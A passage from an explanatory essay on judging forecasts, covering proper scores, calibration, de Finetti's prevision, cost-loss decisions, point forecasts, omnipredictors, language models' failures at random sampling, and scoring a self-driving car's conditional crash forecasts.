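In these cases, the outcome depends on the output. In both derivations above, we could compare reporting 0.8 with reporting 1 because q stayed the same while p changed. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) make the same assumption in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. They describe forecasting as a process in which nature chooses a probability distribution, the forecaster chooses a forecast, and the outcome is drawn at random from nature's distribution. Nobody sees that distribution, so they judge forecasters only on pairs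 of forecasts and outcomes. The forecaster does not affect the draw, so even the best forecast leaves the chance of rain unchanged. A chess program's move does affect its chance of winning, and the best move is the one that makes a win most likely.

A proper score measures foresight only if the forecaster didn't choose the outcome. Suppose a runner announces a 99% chance that her marathon will take more than four hours, then sits down on a bench at the halfway mark until the four hours have passed. Her log loss is 0.01, an excellent score, but it shows no foresight because she made the outcome happen. Milder versions of this problem arise whenever a forecast affects what happens.

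Passing this test doesn't show how anyone is using an output. The steering angles in the parked-lorry example pass it, because the drivers had chosen them before the system produced anything, but nobody should steer by the angle that scored best. Engineers also use proper scores as training rewards, so a system trained on a reward may still have learned to predict.

The criterion can also fail in the opposite direction, since some honest statements about an uncertain quantity have no strictly proper score. One example is a report of the variance alone, which measures how widely a quantity is likely to spread around its average. Suppose a scoring rule always gave the lowest expected penalty for an honest report of the variance of tomorrow's temperature. A forecaster who is sure of 10 degrees should then report a variance of 0, and so should one who is sure of 20 degrees. A third forecaster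 thinks that 10 and 20 are equally likely, so her expected penalty for any report is the average of theirs. A report of 0 minimises both of their penalties and therefore hers too, even though the variance she believes in is 25. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the difficulty disappears if she reports the average together with the variance, because a proper score exists for the pair.

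## Judging whether a distribution of heights is a prediction

A bell curve labelled "height of adults" could describe people somebody has already measured, a person nobody has measured yet, or people who don't exist. It is a prediction in only some of these cases.

### Three uses of one curve

If a nurse measures 1,000 adults and draws the curve to summarise their heights, the curve is a description. She can check it by comparing the share of them who were between 160 and 180 centimetres tall with the area under the curve between those heights. If the two differ, she has drawn the curve badly, but she hasn't made a wrong prediction, because she already had all the heights.

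Now a colleague asks her how tall the next adult through the clinic door will be, and she hands over the same sheet. The curve is now a forecast, because it gives probabilities for a height she hasn't seen, and it can be scored once that person is measured. It also relies on a new assumption, that the next visitor resembles the people on her list. If a volleyball team has booked the clinic for the afternoon, the forecast will be poor even though the curve still describes her list as well as before.

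A game designer might use the same curve to assign heights to 500 imaginary townspeople. Because the townspeople are imaginary, no measurement can show that one of them should have been 4 centimetres taller. The designer can only check whether the 500 heights as a group match the curve, and they may match it perfectly even if the curve describes real people's heights badly.

A curve can also be a forecast for a population that nobody has measured, such as the adults of a town that has never had a health survey. It forecasts the town's histogram, the chart of how many people fall into each range of heights. The curve on the sheet puts about 16% of adults above 180 centimetres. If a survey of the whole town finds 30%, the forecast was wrong. A forecast about one visitor to a clinic is harder to judge, because that visitor's height can't show that the forecast was wrong.

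### Three forecasters and a tall man

Suppose the door leads to the men's changing room of a gym, and the heights of the men who use it follow a bell curve with a mean of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7, so about two-thirds of them are between 168 and 182. Three forecasters each give a bell curve for the height of the next man through the door. All have the right mean, but their standard deviations are 3, 7 and 15.

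Log loss, the penalty that is lowest on average for an honest forecast, needs a small change here. The probability of any exact height is zero, so the penalty uses the height of the curve at the man's height, which is roughly the probability of the surrounding centimetre. For a curve with standard deviation s and a man of height x, it is

ln s + ½ ln(2π) + (x − 175)² / (2s²).

The first term increases the penalty as the curve gets wider, whatever the next man's height. The last term adds a penalty for a miss, and the same miss adds more when the curve is narrower. Replacing (x − 175)² with its average, 7² = 49, gives the expected penalty. Suppose the next man is 186 centimetres tall.

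| Standard deviation in the forecast | Log loss for a man of 186 cm | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.74 | 4.74 |
| 7 | 4.10 | 3.36 |
| 15 | 3.90 | 3.74 |

The forecaster with the much-too-wide curve gets the best score on this man, although the forecaster who used 7 had the distribution exactly right. The wide curve scores better than the true one for the roughly 16% of men who are more than 9.8 centimetres from the mean, and the narrow curve does so for the 46% who are within 4.3 centimetres of it. The true curve therefore gets the best of the three scores for only 37% of men. It still has the lowest average because its score is never much worse than the best, while the narrow curve scores far worse on tall and short men.

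The differences in average penalty soon outweigh luck. After ten men, the wide forecaster has about a 3% chance of a lower total penalty than the true forecaster, and the narrow forecaster has about a 4% chance. After twenty men, each chance is below 1%.

Real forecasters don't know that the mean is 175 and the standard deviation is 7. They have to estimate both from people already measured, so the best description and the best forecast differ slightly. Shalizi (2026), in *Predictive Distributions in Statistics*, discusses the simple method of plugging the estimates into the curve, which ignores that a different sample would have given different estimates. Suppose a forecaster knows the standard deviation but estimates the mean from five men. Her estimate will typically be off by about 7/√5 = 3.1 centimetres, so her curve for the sixth man should have a standard deviation of √(49 + 9.8),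 or about 7.7. Widening the curve this way improves her expected log loss by less than 0.01. Shalizi lists accepting plugged-in estimates as one reasonable response, and notes that both they and the usual Bayesian alternative can approach the true distribution as the data grow.

### Calibration, sharpness and the person's sex

A forecaster's average penalty doesn't show what is wrong with the curves. Gneiting and colleagues distinguish sharpness from calibration and recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Sharpness is how narrowly a curve is concentrated, so anyone can assess it before the men are measured. Calibration also depends on the measured heights, so checking it requires both the curves and the measurements.

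One quick check is to count how many of the men fall in the middle half of each curve, which should contain 50% of them. It contains 50% for the forecaster who used 7, 85% for the wide curve, and only 23% for the narrow one. The narrow curve is the sharpest of the three, but its forecaster can't predict heights that precisely.

A more thorough check also works when the curve differs from person to person. For each person, the checker records what fraction of the area under the curve lies below the person's actual height. If the forecasts are calibrated, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them in each tenth of the range.

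Suppose the forecasters now stand at the gym's front door, which equal numbers of men and women use. The women's heights have a mean of 161 centimetres and, like the men's, a standard deviation of 7. One forecaster gives the same curve for everybody, with a mean of 168 and a standard deviation of about 10, which matches the visitors as a whole. Another first checks each person's sex on the membership list, then gives the men's curve for a man and the women's curve for a woman. Both are calibrated, since each curve matches the heights of the people to whom it applies. But the second forecaster's curves are narrower, and her expected log loss is 3.36, compared with 3.70 for the first. Knowing each person's sex makes her forecasts sharper without making them less calibrated, just as Ben's forecasts of rain were sharper than Ann's.

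This only works if the extra information is right. Suppose a third forecaster mixes up the columns of the list and gives the women's curve for every man and the men's curve for every woman. Her curves are as sharp as those of the forecaster who read the list correctly, and their average matches the histogram of all the visitors, a property that Gneiting and colleagues call marginal calibration. Yet her expected log loss is 5.36, far worse than that of the forecaster who never looked at the list. Forecasts for individuals can therefore be terrible even when their average matches the population's histogram perfectly.

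Evenly spread fractions don't prove that the forecasts are good either. Gneiting and colleagues simulated an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a master forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student always centres the curve too high, another centres it too low, and the third makes it too wide. Every forecast was wrong, but over 10,000 forecasts the errors nearly cancelled out and the fractions looked almost perfectly even. In the changing room example, the first two students would be off by 3.5 centimetres and the third would use a standard deviation of 9.1 centimetres. Their expected log loss would average 3.47, compared with 3.36 for the true curve, so with enough men a proper score would show that their forecasts were worse.

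### Whether any height can refute a curve

A sceptic could accept the arithmetic and still deny that the curve predicts anything. All three forecasters gave some probability to 186 centimetres, but also to 150 and to 210. Since their curves rule out no height, no height can contradict them. By contrast, "The next man will be 178 centimetres tall" can turn out false, and it seems odd to call something a prediction if it can't.

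Repeated scoring lets people choose between forecasters with a known chance of error that shrinks as more heights are scored. It can't strictly refute a forecast, so the sceptic is right about a single height and even about twenty, because a run of twenty unusually tall men is possible under any of the curves. But people rarely need a strict refutation. The narrow forecaster can always blame bad luck, but after twenty men she will almost always have the higher total penalty.

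The next man already has a definite height as he walks towards the door, so it isn't obvious what fact a probability about him could match. Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, asks how a prediction of 0.6 differs from one of 0.9 if the event either happens or doesn't. He answers that the difference appears in sets of predictions. He calls predictions calibrated on a finite set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. This is broader than the usual definition, because the predictions in the set don't have to be equal.

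Suppose the gym wants to lend an extra-long bathrobe to anyone taller than 184 centimetres, and it expects 50 men and 50 women. By the curves above, each man has about a 10% chance of needing a robe and each woman almost none, so the probabilities add up to 5. If these probabilities are calibrated on these visitors, the gym will need exactly five robes, although nobody can say in advance who will wear them.

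Höltgen then uses an example to show how such predictions are useful. Someone loses 1 unit of wellbeing by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by getting caught in the rain without one, so her expected loss is lower with the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. Suppose that over 100 days she hears a forecast of 10% on 60 days and 60% on the other 40, and carries the umbrella only on those 40. If the forecasts are calibrated within each group, it rains on 6 of the 60 days and stays dry on 16 of the 40. She loses 6 × 3 = 18 units on the days without the umbrella and 16 on the days with it, 34 in all. She can work out this total in advance without knowing which days will be wet. She would lose 70 units if she always carried the umbrella and 90 if she never did.

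Calibration alone doesn't get her to 34, as Höltgen points out. Like Ann's constant 50%, a forecast of 30% every day would be calibrated here, but she would carry the umbrella every day and lose 70. The guarantee also requires the forecasts to be calibrated on the right set of days. Once they are, it is close to simple arithmetic, but nobody can be sure that they are until the days are over. The more finely she wants to adapt her decisions, the more sets of days the forecasts have to be calibrated on. To compare every possible combination of 100 decisions in this way, she would need forecasts that are always 0 or 1 and always right.

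Even so, this answers the worry about the man at the door. Höltgen argues that probabilities are outputs of prediction methods, not properties of the event. A method that ignores sex gives the next visitor to the gym about a 5% chance of being taller than 184 centimetres, and a method that uses the membership list gives a man about 10%. Neither number need be a mistake, even when both are about the same man, because each can be calibrated on the visitors its method treats alike.

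### Prediction and prevision

The statistician Bruno de Finetti would have agreed with the sceptic that the curve is not a "prediction", but he would still have valued it. He warned readers of his *Theory of Probability* (1974) that "prevision is not prediction", as Biedermann, Bozza and Taroni recount in *Prediction in forensic science* (2015). He used "prediction" for trying to name the alternative that will occur, which he thought would-be prophets and sometimes experts did. He preferred considering all the alternatives and distributing one's expectations among them, which he called "prevision".

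In de Finetti's terms, "178 centimetres" is a prediction about the next visitor, and the bell curve is a prevision because it spreads probability over many heights. The prediction is easier to prove wrong, but it leaves out how far off it may be, which anyone choosing the height of a doorway needs to know. The same curve is a prediction if it is a claim about the histogram of heights in an unmeasured town, because it picks out one of the many shapes that a survey might find. A prevision about the town would have to give probabilities to many different histograms.

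Biedermann and colleagues revive the distinction because the word "predict" can be misunderstood in court. Forensic geneticists often speak of "predicting" the eye colour of whoever left a bloodstain, when they have only a set of probabilities. Judges and jurors may think the scientist has asserted a colour. Biedermann and colleagues would also call this inference, because the donor's eyes already have their colour. They keep the term "predictive distribution" for observations still to come, such as the result of a further genetic test on material from the same person. Prevision covers both cases, because de Finetti also applied it to past and present facts that the person making it doesn't know.

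Their concern about juries is reasonable, but it applies to people who hear the word without the numbers. Gneiting and colleagues treat a whole distribution as a forecast throughout, and nobody looking at the curve could mistake it for a claim of certainty. By either standard, the nurse's summary of her 1,000 patients is neither a prediction nor a prevision for her, because she is certain of all their heights. For a colleague who hasn't seen the list of heights, the same curve could be a prevision about a patient already on it.

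### Drawing imaginary people

The game designer's recipe raises a different problem, which researchers have studied by asking language models to draw the numbers. If someone asks a model for one height from a bell curve with a mean of 175 and a standard deviation of 7, then 171, 175 and 186 are all acceptable replies, but a model that replies 175 every time isn't following the recipe. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, contrast this with a mathematics problem, where a program can check each answer. Every outcome to which the recipe gives some probability is a valid draw, so a model's draws have to be judged by how often each outcome appears.

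They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model further trained to follow instructions. One prompt told it that a coin lands on heads with probability 0.005 and on tails with probability 0.995, and asked it to flip the coin once and answer with one word. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. Yet in five of the six families of distributions they tried, it stated the right family and parameters for 90% to 100% of the examples.

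To score the draws, Arabi and colleagues put them in groups, usually of 500, and compared the frequency of each outcome with its probability in the recipe. Their measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences, and it runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Even a perfect sampler would seldom score 0, because of chance, so they subtracted the average distance of a perfect sampler making the same number of draws. For ten flips of a fair coin, that average is 0.12. A model that produces seven heads in ten has a distance of 0.20, which gives an adjusted score of 0.08.

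They also used groups to train the model. Giving every draw the same group score would not have helped, because their training method subtracts the group's average reward from each draw's reward, which leaves zero when all the rewards are equal. So they gave each draw its own reward, equal to twice the difference between the outcome's probability in the recipe and its frequency among the other draws. Suppose 43 of 64 flips of the 0.005 coin come up heads. Each "Heads" then gets a reward of 2 × (0.005 − 42/63) = −1.32, and each "Tails" gets 2 × (0.995 − 20/63) = 1.36. If only one of the 64 flips had come up heads, that "Heads" would have gotten a reward of 0.01.

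After training, the model's probability of heads for this coin fell from 0.678 to 0.041, which is much better but still eight times too high. On 100 distributions from families not included in the training, the typical error fell by 36%.

The evidence is mixed on whether this small untrained model represented the distribution correctly but couldn't draw from it. The test of whether it could state the distribution was easy. For one family, the question described repeated trials that each succeed with probability 0.551, and the model had to name the distribution and repeat the 0.551. When Arabi and colleagues asked it to list outcomes with their probabilities, the lists were as inaccurate as its draws.

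The case is stronger for larger models. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 separate calls, but gave the right split when asked to describe the distribution. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so its choice depended on the instruction. It behaved as if they had asked for the more likely letter. Naming that letter is a prediction in de Finetti's sense, not a draw from the distribution.

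A description that repeats numbers from the prompt proves little, so Jang and colleagues' test on 100 survey questions, where the prompt didn't contain the answer, is more informative. They compared GPT-4o's output with the replies of real Americans. The total variation distance was 0.46 when the model played one respondent at a time and they pooled its answers, and 0.22 when they asked it directly for the distribution of replies. Asking this model for percentages is therefore a better way to forecast public opinion than asking it to play many respondents. They also found that the problem with drawing samples grows with instruction training.

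Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, set a task very close to the game designer's. They had six models write 1,000 separate descriptions of a person in a coat. The heights were supposed to follow a bell curve with a mean of 169 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10, and sex and ethnicity had set proportions. The researchers tested the descriptions as a group and reported that the models systematically missed the demographic targets. In a broader test, they asked 11 models for one number per call from each of 15 distributions, and 10 of the models failed on every distribution. A model failed if a statistical test could tell 1,000 of its numbers from the target distribution. A sample that large can reveal small departures, so the count of failures doesn't show how far off the models were.

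*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in Google's Gemini models and traces them partly to difficulty producing randomness. When given a random number, the strongest models could convert it into a draw from the requested distribution. A designer can get around the problem by having ordinary software draw the heights and using the model only to describe the people.

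The failure matters more when the draw is an action. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't guess which. An attacker would succeed 75% of the time against a perfectly random guard. An attacker who had learned these models' inspection patterns would succeed at least 96% of the time, because the models hardly ever inspected some of the servers. No single inspection was a mistake, since the instructions allowed any of the four.

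## Separating a forecast from the action based on it

When a weather app displays "Take an umbrella today", it combines a forecast with a decision. The forecast is the chance of rain. The decision also depends on how much the user minds getting wet compared with carrying an umbrella. Anyone judging the message has to separate the two, because measuring rainfall helps check the forecast but not the user's preferences.

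### The cost-loss rule

The farmer with the 20% threshold for frost was following a rule that meteorologists apply to many decisions. If protection costs C and bad weather causes a loss of L without it, protection is worthwhile whenever the chance of bad weather is more than C/L. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, apply the rule to a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella and a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city before a hurricane. The governor's L includes human suffering, and Palmer and Richardson accept that using the rule requires putting a number on it.

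Suppose the forecast is a 30% chance of rain, and two walkers are deciding whether to take an umbrella. Each counts carrying one as a loss of 1. The first is on her way to a job interview and counts a soaking as a loss of 5, so she should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 1/5, or 20%. She takes it and accepts a loss of 1 instead of an expected loss of 1.5. The second is on his way home and counts a soaking as a loss of only 2, so his threshold is 50%. He leaves the umbrella behind, with an expected loss of 0.6 instead of 1. Both choose well, though they act differently on the same forecast. If the day stays dry, that won't show that she chose badly.

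An onlooker can't infer the forecast just from seeing someone carry an umbrella, because rain may be very likely or the person may hate getting wet. Similarly, an onlooker can't infer the prediction behind a car's braking from the braking alone.

The rule uses the forecast probability without adjustment, which makes sense only if the forecasts are calibrated. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states this condition when it applies the rule to icy roads. If it rains on only 15% of the days with a 30% forecast, the first walker should leave her umbrella at home on those days.

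The rule also gives forecasters a reason to publish probabilities instead of just "rain" or "dry". A yes-or-no forecast gives everyone the same threshold for acting, so someone who should act at a 5% chance of rain can't tell a "dry" that means 1% from a "dry" that means 40%. In the newsletter of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Palmer and Richardson compared two of the centre's forecasts of whether more than 5 millimetres of rain would fall in a day. One was a single detailed simulation, and the other was an ensemble, a set of simulations in which the share of wet ones serves as the probability. Over Europe in the summer of 2014, the ensemble would have saved users more at every cost-loss ratio. For users with high or low ratios, the single simulation would have saved nothing compared with relying on the long-run frequency of rain.

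A forecaster can also build a decision into the probability itself. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is 30% but announces 60%, because she thinks people ought to carry umbrellas. The second walker then takes his, accepting a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.6. In effect, she has replaced his judgement of how bad a soaking would be with her own. Murphy lists consistency, along with quality and value, as one of three ways for a forecast to be good. Consistency is how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement, so her 60% lacks it even if it rains.

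### Numbers with a choice inside them

Some forecasts include an explicit threshold. In *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021), a warning is right for a user if the chance of the event exceeds her cost-loss ratio. The penalty for a mistake is what it costs her compared with a perfect forecast. For the walker with the interview, a missed warning costs 5 − 1 = 4, since a perfect forecast would still have had her carry the umbrella at a cost of 1. A false alarm costs 1. Two weather services with the same probabilities could issue different warnings if their users have different cost-loss ratios.

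A single number can depend on a choice without showing it. Suppose a builder has to pick the height of a doorway for people whose heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7. The penalty is 99 for each centimetre by which the doorway is too low for someone, because of bruises, and 1 for each centimetre by which it is too high, because of materials and heating. Raising the doorway by one more centimetre adds 1 to the penalty if the next person would have fitted anyway and removes 99 if not, so it is worth doing as long as the chance that the person is taller than the doorway is above 1 in 100. The builder should therefore stop at the 99th percentile, which is 175 + 2.33 × 7, or about 191 centimetres.

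With these costs, a 191-centimetre doorway averages about 19 per person, and a 175-centimetre doorway about 279. But nobody would predict that the next person will be 191 centimetres tall, because a height of 175 centimetres is about 15 times as likely. Someone who saw "191 cm" on the plans without an explanation might mistake it for the builder's prediction of how tall people will be.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives a framework that explains the confusion. In most decisions, the possible actions, such as carrying an umbrella, are different from the possible outcomes, such as rain. When a forecast must be a single number, the possible actions and outcomes are the same set of numbers. The heights of the doorway and the person are both in centimetres, so the height chosen for the doorway can easily be mistaken for a prediction of the person's height. The best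 number is the one with the lowest expected penalty, so it depends on how errors are penalized. Under squared error it is the mean of the forecaster's distribution, and under absolute error it is the median. If errors in one direction are penalized more than errors in the other, as they are for the builder, it is some other percentile.

A user can apply the cost-loss rule by looking at a percentile of the forecast. As *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) points out, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 can act whenever the 90th percentile of the rainfall forecast is above zero, because that means the chance of rain is more than 10%. The builder applies the same rule to each extra centimetre, with a ratio of 0.01.

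Gneiting shows how badly forecast evaluation can go wrong when nobody specifies which number forecasters should report. He simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A statistician knew the true distribution each day and reported its mean. An optimist always reported 5, and a pessimist always reported 0.05. Mr Bayes had the same information as the statistician but reported the best number for each score.

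| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Mr Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Although the pessimist and the optimist know nothing about the asset on a given day, the pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist beats her on relative error, which is the size of the error divided by the forecast. The statistician and Mr Bayes have identical beliefs, so their scores differ only because they report different forecasts. Gneiting wants whoever requests a forecast either to disclose the score in advance or to ask for a particular feature of the distribution, such as its mean.

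In this sense, the builder's number is also a kind of prediction. If someone asks for the height that 99% of users will be below, 191 centimetres is a good answer. Measuring enough users would show whether that answer is right, but not whether 99% was the right choice, because the builder chose it by weighing bruises against the cost of heating.

### Whether good predictors agree and good steerers don't

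In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good predictors converge but good steerers need not, because they can steer toward different destinations. They conclude that more computing power and data may correct a system's mistaken predictions but won't move its aims closer to the ones its designers wanted.

Aesop's fox illustrates the danger of mixing a forecast with the action based on it. He can't reach some grapes and decides that they were probably sour. If he later refuses to buy the grapes cheaply, his failure to reach them has distorted his prediction of how they taste, and he goes without grapes he would have liked.

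The cost-loss rule supports the first half of their argument. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the true probability gives the lowest avoidable expense at every cost ratio, so both walkers would want the same forecast if they could have a perfect one, but they might prefer different imperfect forecasts. The paper compares formulas for combining several people's probabilities into one. In one situation, four formulas did equally well for a user with a cost ratio of 0.5. At a ratio of 0.2, a plain average and a geometric average both did worse than the best formula, with an expense of 0.182 in one case against a minimum of 0.165.

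*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) cites a proof by Holzmann and Eulert about forecasts that consist of a single number. If two forecasters make ideal use of their information, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one is preferable under every score suited to the task. But real forecasts are rarely ideal, so this guarantee may not hold. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this when they say that the ways of failing are more varied than the ways of succeeding. Convergence is a claim about very good predictors with the same information and target.

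Once someone has supplied the goal, steering can be compared as strictly as prediction. Two chess programs both aim at checkmate, and a thousand games between them will show which one steers better. Likewise, two people should carry umbrellas on the same days if they have the same forecast and equally mind getting wet and carrying an umbrella. The goal is a free parameter, which is a good reason to ask for it before judging an action, but doesn't make the judgement a matter of taste.

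### When a forecast is enough

The walkers could use a forecast without knowing what causes rain, because their umbrellas don't affect whether it rains. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts the umbrella decision with that of a policymaker who faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. Even with an excellent forecast, she might not know what to do, because her decision depends on whether dancing causes rain.

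They write the payoff as π(X₀, Y), where X₀ is the action and Y is the outcome. A small change in the action then changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct effect of the action with the outcome held fixed. An umbrella is useful in the rain and otherwise a nuisance, so working out this term requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the effect of the action through the outcome, and it requires causal knowledge. The second term is zero for the umbrella. The first term is zero for the rain dance, because the example leaves out the effort of dancing.

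Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. The operation costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Among 98,090 patients who had it in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later. The researchers trained a model on two-thirds of these patients, using insurance claims from before the operation, and tested it on the rest. Among the tenth of test patients that the model rated riskiest, about 24% died in that period. The researchers excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them, and the decision would then have depended partly on the surgery's effect on survival.

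Even this forecast doesn't determine who should have surgery. They estimate that reassigning operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Someone still has to decide how bad it is to wait in pain. The decision also relies on knowing that the operation relieves pain, just as the walkers rely on knowing that umbrellas keep them dry. A forecast is enough when people already know what the action does and the action doesn't affect the predicted event.

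The point of acting is often to change the predicted event. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas, Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a college official who wants to stop first-year students from dropping out. Suppose half the students work too many hours at a job, half are behind in calculus, and the two problems occur independently. Either problem is enough to make a student leave. Of every 100 students, 25 have neither problem, 25 only the job problem, 25 only the calculus problem, and 25 both. The official can fix one problem per student, with financial aid or tutoring, and each fix costs 40% of the value of keeping a student.

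A perfect forecast of who will leave would give her a list of 75 students but not their problems. Tutoring all of them would cost 75 × 0.4 = 30 and keep 25, a loss of 5. She would do better to do nothing, so the forecast is worth nothing to her. If she instead knows only which students are overworked, she can give aid to those 50 and tutor the other 50. This costs 40 and keeps 50 students who would have left, a gain of 10. If she has only a list of the students whose sole problem is calculus, she can tutor those 25, which costs 10 and keeps all of them, a gain of 15.

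Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for yes-or-no causes and outcomes. Knowing the outcome perfectly is the most useful single measurement only if the same action would produce a good outcome for everybody. They conclude that the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for improving it. The umbrella example is an exception if the outcome is whether the walker gets wet, because the same action works for everyone.

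"Almost never" describes the possible patterns of cause and effect in their model, not how often real officials have a single remedy that works for everyone. The model also assumes that the official knows how the problems lead students to leave. If she didn't know that calculus mattered, a list of students behind in it would be much less useful.

### One forecast for many decisions

One response to such gaps is to train the model with the decision in mind. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) prove in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* that, among models that predict how a system will respond to actions, the one that fits the data best doesn't necessarily lead to the best decisions. To guide a choice, a model only has to rank the best action first, and its other estimates can be wrong. In the frost example, a forecast of 15% did the farmer no harm when the true chance was 5%.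 But a model fitted to her threshold might give bad advice to a neighbour whose threshold is 10%.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, take the opposite approach, looking for a model that can be trained once and used for many decisions, which its designers often don't know in advance. A hospital's estimate of whether someone has an infectious disease might determine whether they can go for a stroll or whether they can work in a nursing home, where a mistake would be much worse. Ordinary training uses one loss, or way of penalising mistakes, and may discard information that another decision needs. Suppose a quantity is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1. Its mean is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and its median is about 0.83, and a model that has learned only one of these can't supply the other.

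If the outcome is yes or no, each user could work out her best action from the true probability, as the walkers did. But in general, nobody can learn the true probabilities from data. An omnipredictor provides a substitute. A user treats its outputs as if they were true probabilities and converts them into actions for her own loss, without going back to the data. For every loss in a broad family, she is guaranteed to do almost as well as the best rule for that loss in a fixed comparison set.

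Gopalan and colleagues obtain this guarantee from multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30% of them do have it. If a simple rule could pick out 200 of these patients, 60% of whom have the disease, some users could do better by following the rule than by trusting the forecast. Multicalibration ensures that no rule in the comparison set offers such an improvement. It systematically extends the requirement in Höltgen's umbrella example, where the carrier needed forecasts calibrated on every set of days she wanted to treat differently.

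The guarantee is relative to the comparison set, so an omnipredictor can be poor if every rule in the set is poor. The main result also covers only convex losses, for which each further step away from the best action adds at least as much loss as the one before. Gopalan and colleagues show that multicalibration may not be enough for other losses. Multicalibration also takes a lot of data, according to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), which describes later work that reaches omnipredictors through weaker conditions.

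A single number isn't enough to forecast heights, because a builder who knows only that the mean is 175 centimetres can't work out the 99th percentile. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) handles numerical outcomes by having the model predict several statistics, chosen so that users can combine them to approximate their own losses.

Omnipredictors allow for different losses, but they assume the user's action won't change the outcome. The college official could use one to decide how many rooms to reserve for second-year students, which is an umbrella problem. To decide whom to tutor, she would still need to know why each student was likely to leave.

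## Judging a car that avoids a collision

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a van enters its lane 30 metres ahead. The car may produce several outputs in the second before it acts to avoid the van, and judging each one requires different evidence.

| Output | Example | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| The van's path | 4 metres into the lane after one second | The van's recorded position |
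| The chance of a crash if the car keeps going | 0.9 | Whether they crash, if the car does keep going |
| The steering angle a human driver would choose | 8 degrees left | The angle a human driver chose in the same situation |
| The steering angle the planner selects | 12 degrees left | Whether the car stays safe and makes progress |

Recordings give engineers labels for the van's path and the human's steering angle. The planner's own angle has no label, because its quality depends on what happens after the car turns. Gao and colleagues similarly argue that a plausible sequence of actions isn't enough for a robot, because completing a task depends on the actions' physical effects.

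Some of these outputs are visible in PDM-Closed, a planner that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) describe in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. They built it for nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The planner first forecasts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will be over the next eight seconds by assuming that each keeps its speed and direction. It then draws up 15 plans by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, and simulates four seconds of each. It scores the plans for obeying traffic rules, making progress and keeping the ride comfortable, and follows the one with the highest score. If it predicts a collision within two seconds even under that plan, it makes an emergency stop.

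Anyone with a recording can check this planner's forecasts of other road users. If it predicted that the van would be 4 metres into the lane after one second and the van was 5 metres in, the error is 1 metre. But the scores of the 15 plans also depend on how much weight the designers gave to comfort and progress, and no recording could show that those weights were wrong. Even these crude forecasts help the car drive. When Dauner and colleagues removed them, the planner's driving score fell from 92 to 86 out of 100.

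The van's path is a clean label only over a short period, such as half a second, because the van's driver then has little time to react to the car. Over four seconds, he may stop because the car is bearing down on him or carry on because it is braking, so a forecast that far ahead has to specify what the car will do.

### A crash that didn't happen

Suppose the software predicts a 0.9 chance of a crash if the car keeps going and a 0.02 chance if it brakes. The car brakes and hits nothing.

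The 0.9 was a conditional forecast of what would happen if the car kept going, and the car didn't keep going. Scoring it against "no crash" gives a log loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.30, far worse than the 0.69 for a forecast of 50%, and penalises what may have been an excellent forecast. Only the 0.02 can be scored against the outcome, and its log loss is −ln 0.98 = 0.02.

Training on the mistaken penalty would be dangerous. In situations like this one, the car brakes every time and crashes 2% of the time, so the software would get the lowest average penalty by reporting 0.02 for "keeps going" as well. With the same predicted risk either way, the car would no longer brake, and nine in ten of these situations would end in a crash. The algorithm that rated patients with asthma as low-risk was wrong in the same way, because it did not account for the effect of their treatment.

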